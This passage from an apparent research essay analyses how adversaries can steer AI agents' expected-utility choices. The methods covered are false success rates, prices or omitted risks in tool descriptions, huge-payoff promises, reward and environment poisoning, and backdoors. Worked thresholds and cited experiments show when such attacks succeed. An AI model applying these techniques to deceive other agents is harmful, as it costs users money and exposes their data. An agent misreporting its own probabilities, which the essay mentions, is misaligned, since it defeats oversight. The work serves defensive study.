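# Manipulating an AI Agent's Expected-Utility Calculations with False Outcomes and Options

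## How an agent compares its options and where an adversary can interfere

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most current agents are language models with access to tools, which are outside functions such as a web search, a payment or a database query. Often the agent has to choose between several tools that could do the same job but differ in price and reliability. The standard method in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible result of an action by its probability, add these up, subtract the action's cost, and choose the action with the highest total.

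The same account shows how an outsider could steer an agent without changing its goal. The goal supplies only some of the numbers in the calculation. The probabilities, the prices and the list of available actions come from elsewhere, often from text that strangers wrote, so an agent can reason correctly from false figures and still choose the wrong tool. This kind of manipulation is less familiar than prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent obeys them. Here the agent is misled by false information, such as a false success rate, without following any instruction from the attacker.

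### The calculation and its inputs

Write *a* for an action the agent could take and *o* for a possible outcome of it. The expected utility of *a* is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o) − cost(a)

Here P(o | a) is the agent's outcome belief, the probability it gives to result *o* following from action *a*. U(o) is the worth of that result, which depends on the agent's objective, the goal its operator has set as instructions, a utility function or a reward function. The cost may be money, time, computation or a user's patience, and it has to be in the same units as the utilities. The agent calculates the sum for every action on its list and chooses the action with the largest result. The list is a fourth input, which is easy to overlook because the formula has no symbol for it, and the agent can't score an option that isn't on it.

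Take an agent with one task to finish and three ways of finishing it. Success is worth 10 and failure 0.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected value before cost | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Tool B | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ask the user | 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The agent chooses tool A. To change that choice, an adversary must overcome the decision margin, which is the gap between the best option and the option the adversary wants chosen. The margin is 3 for an adversary who runs tool B and wants the agent to use it, and 2 for one who only wants the agent to bother its user.

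Now suppose someone falsely persuades the agent that tool A is offline. The agent removes A from its list, scores the other two options using accurate beliefs and unchanged utilities, and asks the user. It loses 2 points of expected utility as a result.

### Controllers that score each call

Some developers write the comparison into software. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, wrapped a controller around a language model that answers questions requiring several linked facts. At each step the controller considers five actions (respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify, stop) and scores each of them given the current state *s* of the task:

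U(a | s) = Gain − λ₁ × StepCost − λ₂ × Uncertainty − λ₃ × Redundancy

The three λ weights let an operator make the agent use fewer resources or act more carefully. The score resembles expected utility with two extra penalties. The language model estimates the gain and the uncertainty after reading a summary of the query, its recent actions and the tool outputs, so text from a tool can influence the score through these estimates. The software clips each estimate to between 0 and 1, which limits how far one extreme estimate can shift the result.

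Liu and colleagues do not claim that these estimates are calibrated probabilities, and their results support that caution. The correlation with the quality of the final answer was 0.15 for estimated gain and 0.01 for uncertainty. The controller also did worse than ReAct, the common loop in which a model alternates freely between reasoning and tool calls. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a standard test set, it had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.236 against ReAct's 0.266, and it used more than twice as many tokens. They used one base model throughout and do not identify it in their experimental set-up. The controller does keep a record that lets an operator look up which term drove a bad choice, but the operator can't tell from it whether the number in that term was true.

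*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that learns to predict each candidate action's task success, interaction cost and risk of a critical error, instead of asking the model for these predictions. It combines them through a fixed utility function and selects the action with the highest result. The training data come from counterfactual rollouts, which means running the task onward under different actions to see how each turns out. The paper also shows that with a single random rollout per action, the observed ranking may disagree with the ranking by expected utility. In the three-option example, suppose A and B are each run once, independently. B looks better if both succeed, because it nets 9 and A nets 8, and it also looks better whenever A fails. A looks better only when it succeeds and B fails, which happens 45% of the time, so a single trial of each tool favours the worse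 tool more often than not.

For the simplest choice, between calling a tool and answering from memory, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) derives a one-line rule. A call pays if and only if

P(correct | tool) − P(correct | memory) > (λ / R) × (cost of tool − cost of memory)

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ the weight on cost. The rule works equally well between two tools. With R at 10 and λ at 1, tool A's extra reliability over tool B is 0.4 and its extra cost comes to 0.1, so A is worth the money. *ToolGate* (2026) puts the same thought in terms of the value of information, an idea it takes from Howard's work of 1966: seek outside evidence only when the expected improvement in the final result exceeds the cost of getting it. It adds that no single run reveals the exact value of a call, because nobody sees how that run would have gone without it. An agent therefore has trouble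 learning from its own experience that somebody oversold it a tool.

### Choosing by reading descriptions

Most agents have no such controller. The language model receives the user's request and a tool description for each tool (its name, some explanatory text and a parameter list), then writes a call to one of the tools. There is no explicit expected-utility sum, but we can still ask whether the agent's choices match those the sum would give.

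*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same tasks without a tool, with a mandatory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. The difference between the first two scores on each item gives the true utility of calling the tool, and the model's choice in the third condition shows its perceived utility. Six of the models were open, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tools were a web search and a calculator, each tested on three tasks.

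On one of the search tasks, which involved describing 500 entities from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when required to search and 0.85 when free to choose. Searching only on the items where hindsight showed it would help would have scored 0.94. That ideal policy searches on 39% of the items. GPT-5.5 searched on 32%, which is close, but many of its searches were on the wrong items. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, when always searching would have scored 0.83, while Llama-3.2-3B searched every time. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that were weak without it but worsened 32% of those that were already strong.

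Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activations. The classifier for need, which predicts whether a model can manage without help, generally outperformed the model's own report. Classifiers for utility brought little improvement. They explain that need depends only on the model and the task, whereas utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. Utility is the more attractive target for an adversary because a model has some internal evidence about whether it knows an answer, but very little about whether a stranger's tool works as advertised.

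### Planning with stated prices

Cost is one input to an agent's comparison of options. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten models plan travel tasks when every tool has a stated price. An agent can use single-step tools, priced at random between 15 and 25, or composite tools, which bundle several steps for the sum of their prices plus random noise. Different routes reach the same goal, and the agent has to find the cheapest.

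GPT-5 followed the cheapest sequence exactly in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. At five steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 59.8% and GPT-4o only 13.7%, barely above the 10.8% achieved by a simple rule that always takes the tool with the lowest average price. GPT-4o still completed 90% of its tasks. Such an agent overpays without visibly failing, which helps anyone who profits from the overpayment.

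When prices changed mid-task without announcement, GPT-5's score dropped by around 20 percentage points, and it scored 34.9% in the hardest version of that test. The models coped better with announced tool bans, even though a ban changed the best route more than a price change did. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent has to notice an unannounced change before it can replan. They also found that models did better when composite prices differed more from the sum of their parts. Larger gaps between routes are easier to spot, so an agent's choices may be unreliable when its options are close in price, even if every price is accurate. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well plan better.

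### Whether language models have beliefs and utilities

As used so far, "belief" and "utility" might be only figures of speech. We can use the expected-utility formula to predict how a given falsehood will change a model's choices if the model holds something that works like a probability and acts on it. If its choices depend only on wording, false information may still change them, but we can't calculate when.

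In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families sequences of nine coding contracts. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Each task had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every one. The model stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it.

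At each level of accumulated profit *w*, nearly all of a model's decisions fitted a threshold rule of accepting if the stated chance was above some value p(w) and declining if it was below. A rational agent should be indifferent at the threshold, which gives the equation p(w) × u(w+1) + (1 − p(w)) × u(w−1) = u(w). Solving it step by step recovers a utility function for money. For every model, this function rose with profit and showed risk aversion. The models therefore behaved approximately as expected-utility maximisers, given their own estimates.

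Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after failing about half the tasks it had taken on. GPT-4.1 kept accepting tasks and made a profit of about zero, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down roughly half the offers and earned money. An agent that reasons soundly from wrong estimates can still choose badly, which is why false information is useful to an attacker. However, the experiment's design makes the models' decisions look more consistent with their estimates than they might otherwise be. Each model gave its probability and its decision in a single reply, and having just written "40%" is an obvious cue to write "no".

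Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed that cue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Given some facts about a patient, the model had to state the probability of a condition in one conversation and diagnose it, rule it out or defer in the other. They tested GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying, for a total of sixteen combinations.

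The standard is looser than strict maximisation. It admits any agent that picks its mix of actions to maximise expected utility minus a penalty term, which includes noisy and cautious agents, and it assumes nothing about what the agent values. Two conditions together determine whether any such agent could hold the stated probability and act as the model did. The first, sufficiency, is that the model's decision should carry no information about whether the patient is ill beyond what the stated probability already gives. If it does, the stated probability left out information that influenced the decision. The second, monotonicity, is that as the stated probability of illness rises, choices should shift towards the actions that make more sense for a sick patient.

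Sufficiency failed in all sixteen combinations, mostly by modest amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, though the intervals for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal effort include zero. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations, six more were compatible with a weak form of it, and Llama 4 Scout violated it on fever. Even satisfying both conditions perfectly would prove little about the model's internals, since, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and still satisfy them.

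A model's stated probability may be a noisy measure of a more stable underlying belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this by asking models sixteen differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social-science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. They then checked whether a single degree of belief, inferred for each case, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models it could, ranking answers correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons, and the predictions carried over to framings and fields not used in the fitting. Weaker models did much worse. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had found that models' stated beliefs conflicted with their actions and that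 their choices flipped with the framing. Smolin and Wilder found the same effects, but much weaker in the strongest models. They also found that beliefs shifted meaningfully while a model reasoned.

An adversary can exploit an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent without telling it anything false, provided the agent bets on its stated odds. An agent that gives 0.6 to a tool succeeding and 0.6 to the same tool failing should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 on success and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 on failure. It then pays 1.20 and gets back 1 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) measures how exploitable a model's stated probabilities are by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In the medical tasks of Yamin and colleagues, models' overall probabilities often failed to match the weighted average of their probabilities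 for subgroups, and the mismatch was larger than that of a statistical model trained on the true figures. Scale seems to help somewhat. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five families of pre-trained models, the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence.

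Models report their utilities less reliably than their beliefs. In a companion study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four medical tasks and the same models. They asked each model how heavily it weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, then worked out which weights best explained its actual decisions. The weights that models reported for a task in general predicted between 24% and 58% of their decisions, while the fitted weights predicted between 61% and 82%. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted weights, because they come from the same decisions they have to explain, but that probably doesn't fully explain the increase from 24% to 82% for GPT-5 at minimal effort. Telling a model which weights to use usually moved its behaviour in the right direction, though sometimes too far, and in a minority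 of settings moved it the wrong way.

On this evidence, the formula approximates the choices of strong models fairly well and those of weak models only roughly. It predicts the direction in which a changed belief will push the choice better than it predicts the exact point at which the choice will change. An agent's own explanation of why it preferred a tool is poor evidence in a later investigation.

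### Three ways to interfere

The operator of tool B, who wants the agent's business, can interfere in three ways. The operator can claim that B succeeds nine times in ten, so that the agent scores B at 9 − 1 = 8, above A's 7, and calls B. The operator can also plant an instruction to call B and disregard the alternatives. If the agent obeys, it never compares them. Finally, the operator can change what the agent wants. If the value the agent places on success is lowered from 10 to 2, it will choose B even though all its beliefs are true, because A now scores −0.2, B scores 0 and asking the user scores −3.

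The call to B looks the same in all three cases. Yamin and colleagues note that, in general, the same choice fits different preferences under different beliefs, so nobody can recover the preferences without knowing the beliefs. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs the text the agent read and the objective it was pursuing, as well as its actions.

An adversary needs very little access to give an agent false information. It is enough to control something the agent reads, such as a web page, a database record, a tool's description, or the result a tool returns. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools run by others, makes this kind of control ordinary, since whoever runs a tool also writes its description. Prompt injection uses the same channels, but it depends on the language model obeying text it was only supposed to read. Fixing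 that weakness would not stop a model from believing a false success rate, and a filter that looks for commands would not detect a wrong number.

Changing the objective normally takes deeper access, whether to the operator's instructions, a stored goal or the training process. With an agent that learns from rewards, the usual method is reward poisoning, which alters the signal the agent uses to learn which actions are good. A check that compares the current objective with an approved copy might catch a rewritten goal, but it would miss a successful lie about tool B, which leaves the objective unchanged.

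These boundaries sometimes blur. A tool description can legitimately say which jobs the tool is for, but a line recommending it for every job is both a false claim about its usefulness and an instruction to use it. An adversary can bring about the same purchase by misstating a price, which gives the agent false information, or by making the agent care less about money, which changes its objective. Reward poisoning is also hard to classify. If the reward is only evidence about some further goal, a falsified reward gives the agent a false belief, but if maximising the reward *is* the goal, it is harder to say that the agent has made any mistake.

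In revealed-preference experiments, Yamin and colleagues gave models the true probability that each patient was ill. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, combining the true probability with each model's existing weights should have predicted how much it benefited. Instead, predicted and actual gains were weakly negatively correlated, at −0.26. When the weights could change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models acted as though deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis, although nobody had asked them to change their priorities. The experiments did not include false probabilities, but there is no obvious reason why they would leave the weights unchanged when true ones did not.

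## How large a falsehood must be to change the choice

A false figure changes what an agent does only if it changes which option has the highest expected utility. Let *a* be the best option and *b* the option an adversary wants chosen, and let e(a) and e(b) be the errors that false information adds to the agent's estimates of the two. The agent compares EU(a) + e(a) with EU(b) + e(b), so it prefers *b* when

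e(b) − e(a) > EU(a) − EU(b)

The right-hand side is the decision margin. The combined errors must exceed it, whether they come from overrating *b*, underrating *a*, or both. To get *b* chosen, the adversary must also satisfy the same inequality with each other option on the list in place of *a*.

If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the two errors differ by at most 2ε, so they can't change a choice whose margin is larger than 2ε. When a lie does change the choice, the agent's real loss is the margin, because it gets EU(b) instead of EU(a). Exaggerating the lie further does no more harm. The loss is always smaller than the combined error, so small errors in the estimates can cause only a small loss.

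### Lies about success rates and prices

In the three-option example, success is worth 10, so raising a tool's believed success rate by 0.1 raises its expected utility by 1. The table gives the agent's estimates after various lies.

| What the agent believes | Tool A | Tool B | Ask the user | Choice | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 7 | 4 | 5 | A | 0 |
| B is free | 7 | 5 | 5 | A | 0 |
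| B succeeds 95% of the time | 7 | 8.5 | 5 | B | 3 |
| A succeeds 65% of the time | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | Ask the user | 2 |
| B succeeds 65% and A 74% of the time | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5 | B | 3 |

Tool B succeeds half the time, which gives it an expected utility of 4. Its expected utility appears equal to A's at a claimed success rate of 0.8, and the agent chooses B if the claimed rate is any higher. A claim of 0.95 raises B's apparent expected utility to 8.5, but by choosing B the agent loses 3 in expected utility compared with choosing A. A claim of 0.81 would cause the same loss and take more trials to disprove.

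Claiming that B is free raises its expected utility only to 5, which isn't enough to change the choice. A lie about a price can add no more than the price itself, unless the seller pretends to pay the agent. But claiming that B is free does lower the success rate the seller would have to claim for B from 0.8 to 0.7.

Disparaging a competitor may not help the person who does it. If the agent believes A's success rate is below 0.7, it asks the user, because asking was its second-best option and B its third. To win by disparagement alone, B's operator would have to push A's believed success rate below 0.6 and also persuade the agent that asking the user costs more than 6. It is easier to lie about both A and B. Claiming success rates of 0.65 for B and 0.74 for A puts B narrowly ahead, though neither claim would have worked alone. A check that tolerates errors of up to 0.2 in a success rate would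 pass both claims.

An agent may also discount a stranger's claims. Suppose it starts from the true rate of 0.5 and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the rate B's operator claims. Even a claim of certain success then changes the choice only if *w* is above 0.6. An agent that moves halfway estimates B's rate at 0.75 and stays with A. A language model is unlikely to switch at exactly 0.8. Qian and colleagues found that models planned less reliably when their options were close in price, so 0.8 is probably better read as the middle of a range.

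### Promises of very large payoffs

B's operator can exaggerate its success rate only up to 1, but a promised payoff has no upper limit. Suppose using a new tool lowers utility by 1 and supposedly offers a 1% chance of a payoff worth 1,000. Its apparent expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9, so the agent prefers it to A. If the promise is empty, the agent loses 1 and ends up 8 worse off than with A. Discounting the probability by a fixed factor gives little protection. If the agent cuts it to one in 100,000, raising the promised payoff to a million brings the apparent expected utility back to 9.

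Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint on the server engrXiv, argues that anyone can exploit an agent with unbounded utilities in this way. Take an action X that the agent would rather avoid, because its outcome has a utility U(O) below zero. An exploiter promises a reward R for doing X, and the agent gives probability *p* to the exploiter being honest. Then

EU(X) = p × U(R) + U(O)

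The sum becomes positive once U(R) exceeds −U(O)/p, however small *p* is, and the exploiter never has to deliver R. Razdan adds that an exploiter can reverse any of the agent's preferences by attaching such a promise to the lower-ranked option. In effect, this rewrites the agent's utility function from outside, although the stored objective does not change.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies the much older St. Petersburg game to AI agents. The pot starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the game ends at the first tails. The chance of ending on flip *k* is 1/2ᵏ and the payoff is then 2ᵏ dollars, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. An agent that values money linearly would pay any finite price to play, although three games in four pay $4 or less. Discounting later rewards doesn't prevent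 this if the rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

A threat can change an agent's choice just as a promise can. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents a version of Pascal's mugging in which someone threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless a paperclip-maximising AI hands over a few resources. If the agent gives the threat a probability of even 10⁻¹², complying can look better than refusing. The falsehood enters the inequality through e(a), by making the agent's best option look terrible.

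Razdan's argument depends on *p* staying constant as U(R) grows, but an agent may reasonably find larger promises less credible. If it gives a promise of 1,000 a 1% chance of being true, but a promise of a million only a one-in-a-million chance, the expected payoff falls from 10 to 1, and the larger promise is less persuasive. A manipulator can raise the expected payoff without limit only if credibility falls more slowly than the promise grows.

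Bales (2023) makes a different objection in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. An agent that cares about enormous payoffs plausibly has better ways to pursue them than paying an exploiter who may be lying. This objection is strongest for an agent with open-ended goals and many uses for its resources, since an agent choosing between three tools compares only those three. But the tool-choosing agent may value nothing beyond finishing its task, so an exploiter would have nothing large to promise it. Agents with an objective such as profit, where more is always better, are more exposed.

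Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent has to accept these offers. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) defends a rule based on stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. He argues that the rule matches most of the plausible recommendations of expected-value reasoning if the agent has enough background uncertainty about how much value the world will contain. But it doesn't require the agent to accept an option whose advantage rests on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. A cap on utility would also block the exploit. Little evidence exists on how language models respond to such offers. Barkan and colleagues found risk aversion in every model they tested, but the stakes were a few dollars.

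### Coherent preferences and false beliefs

Researchers on AI and decision theory have written a lot about another kind of exploitation, which coherent preferences do prevent. An agent that prefers tool A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap, so after three swaps it has its original tool back and has lost three fees. Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid such traps and will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility.

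The argument relies on a theorem that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, for some set of beliefs and utilities, if it meets four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). It must accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a better one (continuity). Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect must not change which of the two it prefers (independence).

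Bales rejects the argument for several reasons. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent will merely pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers might better spend on other abilities.

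Bales also points out that an agent can satisfy all four conditions and still be exploited in other ways, including by fraudsters who feed it falsehoods. Exploitability in the technical sense means a guaranteed loss, whereas the agent that believed B's claim of 0.95 took a gamble it could have won, and its choice would have been right if the claim had been true. It can also consistently believe that B fails 5% of the time, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The four conditions require an agent's preferences to fit together but don't require its beliefs to be true.

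False information is also easier to use than circular preferences. Bales notes that exploiting circular preferences requires knowing about them and having access to the goods involved. B's operator only needs to know that the agent prefers success to failure.

### Thresholds for agents that learn from rewards

Reward poisoning introduces errors into a learning agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. The usual model of such an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent moves between states and each action determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state. Expected utility corresponds to Q\*(s, a), the expected total of future rewards from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

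Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let an attacker change every reward by up to Δ. They proved that the agent's learned values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones, because the errors in all future rewards add up. Putting that figure in place of ε in the 2ε rule gives their lowest threshold:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest margin in any state) / 2

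If Δ is below Δ₁, the agent ends up with the correct policy despite the attack. A threshold Δ₂, which is at least as high, uses the largest gap between the best action and the attacker's preferred action in the same formula. Below Δ₂ the attacker can't make the agent follow the whole target policy, though the agent may not settle on the correct one either. There is also a level above which the attacker can enforce the target policy in all but a finite number of rounds:

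Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × (largest gap the attacker must overturn) / 2

When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Δ₂ and Δ₃ both equal half the gap. In the three-option example, half the gap is 1.5, because the attacker can add 1.5 to B's rewards and subtract 1.5 from A's. When γ is 0.9, Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂ for the same gap, so the theorems leave a wide range between the two undecided.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated this on a chain of five states with a reward at one end, where the attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall at the other end. Δ₂ was 0.0069 and Δ₃ was 0.132. In simulations, attacks limited to 0.1 per reward still worked, so a limit above Δ₃ is sufficient for success but not necessary. An attacker who also watches the agent's changing estimates can work much faster. With a limit of 1 per reward, such an attack imposed the policy in about 30 steps, while a fixed scheme of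 false rewards with a limit of 0.2 took about 9,400.

These results assume a finite number of states and actions and an agent that uses standard Q-learning (a method that keeps a table of estimated values) and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The attacker knows the environment and can read the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should choose rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions.

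### Falsifying the environment as well as the rewards

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, gave the attacker control over rewards and transitions, the odds of moving from one state to another. In the three-option example, a false success rate is a false transition and a false value for success is a false reward. One of their two victims receives a falsified model of the environment and computes the best plan for it instead of learning by trial.

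They proved a lower bound on how large a change any successful attack on the planner must make, and an upper bound based on an attack they constructed. Both bounds grow with the advantage that other policies have over the attacker's target policy, which is again a decision margin. The lower bound is smaller when the states the agent might reach differ more in value, because changing the odds of reaching them then has a larger effect. Their attack makes an unwanted action look likely to lead to a bad state for as long as that takes a smaller change than lowering the action's reward, and then lowers the reward. Changing the odds alone doesn't always work, because it has no effect if every next state is equally valuable.

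The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the true environment, that every policy keeps visiting every state, and that the agent finds the optimal plan. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the agent uses. Rakhsha and colleagues also consider an agent that learns online, and assume that its mistakes become rarer over time. The attacker falsifies feedback only when this agent departs from the target policy, so the average amount of falsification per step shrinks as the agent learns to follow it.

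### Bounded and unbounded rewards

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied attacks in which every reward, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1. Their attacker also does not change rewards when the agent does what the attacker wants, since otherwise the total tampering would grow in proportion to the number of episodes T. For some environments and target policies, no false rewards succeed under these restrictions.

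A lower limit on rewards can make the attack fail, as in this two-step task. Suppose the target policy earns 0.1 at each step, but a forbidden first move leads to a state where the target action earns 0.9. The attacker can cut the reward for the forbidden move only to 0, and it can't change the 0.9, because the agent earns that by taking the target action. The forbidden route therefore still earns 0.9 in total, while the target policy earns 0.2. Without the lower limit, the attacker could report a reward of −1 for the forbidden move, reducing that route's total to −0.1, which is below the target policy's 0.2.

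Secretly swapping the agent's actions for others isn't always enough either. Combining swapped actions with false rewards works for any target policy, with total tampering that grows roughly as √T. If rewards are unbounded, false rewards alone achieve the same. Both results assume that the agent's shortfall against the best policy also grows no faster than about √T. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

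### Later results

A backdoor makes an agent take an attacker's chosen action whenever a hidden trigger appears. *SleeperNets* (2024) proves that an attacker can't guarantee this in every environment by adding a fixed bonus *c* for the chosen action and a fixed penalty of the same size for others. In the counterexample, an agent that refuses the chosen action loses *c* once but reaches a state where it receives *c* at every later step, so refusing is better whenever the discount factor γ is above ½. An attacker who ignores what happens after the poisoned step may therefore set *c* too low.

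*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap between sufficient and necessary conditions for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action. Its test is an optimisation problem that finds the false rewards giving the target action the largest possible lead in every state the target policy visits. The false rewards must stay within a size limit and leave the target actions' own rewards unchanged. If the lead can be positive, an attacker can impose the policy with an amount of tampering per episode that shrinks towards zero. Otherwise the environment is intrinsically robust, and a successful attack requires total tampering proportional to T, even against a standard learner with no defences. The condition reproduces Δ₃ and a counterexample by Rangi and colleagues as special cases.

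Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test on three simulated control tasks, with up to 20,000 episodes per environment. The attack produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 97 to 100% of the environments classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 93% of those classed as robust. The test ran on learned linear approximations of the tasks, and they caution that its guarantee may not hold for the original tasks.

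### What carries over to language models

Most of these assumptions fail for a language model that chooses tools with fixed weights and receives no rewards. It has no table of values that an attacker could gradually shift, it doesn't repeatedly try every option in every situation, and nothing guarantees that its mistakes become rarer. The thresholds on Δ and the √T bounds on tampering therefore don't directly apply to it. An attacker may need only one false sentence in a tool description, whereas the theorems concern tampering over thousands of episodes.

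The planning agent of Rakhsha and colleagues is the closest match, since it plans from a false description of its environment. But the theorem assumes perfect planning, and the models that Qian and colleagues tested often missed the cheapest plan even when every price was accurate. The attacker is also unlikely to know the agent's true alternatives and values as exactly as the theorem requires.

An agent with fixed weights can still learn from a record of its past tool calls and their results each time it reads that record. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studied this kind of agent and names language models with external tools as a prime example. The agent in the study was a small transformer with GPT-2's architecture, trained to choose between five options by reading its history of choices and rewards.

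Over 500 choices with honest rewards, the agent lost a total of 11.5 compared with always choosing the best option. It lost 59.4 when an attacker falsified about 40% of the rewards, although its weights never changed. Training against such attackers reduced the loss under attack to 24.2 but slightly increased the loss with honest rewards, to 13.0. The protection was narrow, and in a longer experiment an agent trained only against fixed attackers lost about 88 to an attacker that adapted to its behaviour. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test large language models, so the size of the effect on a current tool-using agent is unknown.

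## Tool descriptions that exaggerate a tool's value

An agent deciding whether to use a tool for the first time has only the provider's description to judge it by. A provider who earns money from each call has a reason to make the agent overestimate the tool's results.

### From a catalogue of tools to a call

A large catalogue holds more tools than a language model can usefully read. ToolLLM, one of the systems described in *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 16,000. These systems first run a retriever, a search program that compares the user's request with the text of each tool and passes on the closest matches. The language model then chooses from this shortlist. The text a provider writes for its tool therefore affects the choice twice, first by helping the tool onto the shortlist and then by raising the model's estimate of its value.

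Models choose tools less accurately from longer lists. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) found that, even without an attack, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right tool for 81.7% of requests when it had 10 options and 62.5% when it had 40. Calling a tool doesn't fully correct an agent's mistaken belief about it, because the agent sees only the message the tool returns. The tool can do its advertised job and also something harmful without the agent noticing.

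### What a description can misstate

In the three-option example, B's provider can get the agent to call B by claiming a success rate above 0.8, but not by claiming only that B is free. Descriptions can also mislead about the range of requests a tool can handle and about its safety.

Suppose tool B looks up addresses. It always succeeds with domestic ones and always fails with foreign ones, and requests are split evenly between the two, which gives the 50% success rate in the example. If the description is accurate, the agent uses B for domestic addresses, where it nets 9 against A's 7, and A for foreign ones. If the provider claims that B handles every address, the agent uses it for foreign ones too. There it nets −1 instead of the 7 it would get from A, a loss of 8 per call that B's average doesn't show.

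Safety claims concern outcomes that the agent may leave out of its calculation. Suppose B now really does succeed 95% of the time, but one call in ten passes the user's personal details to a stranger, a harm with a utility of −50. B's true expected utility is 9.5 − 1 − 5 = 3.5. An agent that doesn't know about the leak calculates 8.5 and prefers B to A. The provider can produce this result by omitting the leak from the description, without writing anything false.

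These examples use exact figures, but the descriptions in the experiments below mostly contain general praise. The agent has to turn a word like "reliable" into something like a probability, and researchers can only learn how much weight the agent gives the word by testing.

### Which claims move the choice most

Faghih, Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested many kinds of claim separately in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025). They took 258 requests, each needing one tool, from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. For each request, they gave the model two copies of the tool and edited the description of one. A copy scored a point if the model called it with correct arguments and never with wrong ones.

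They ran every test with the tools in both orders, because order strongly affects which one a model uses. When both copies had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. The tools' names, which ended in 1 and 2, may explain part of this. Sneh and colleagues found that this difference in names alone can drastically change which of two identical tools a model selects.

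The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited copy as the original. A ratio of 1 means the edit had no effect.

| What the edit added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
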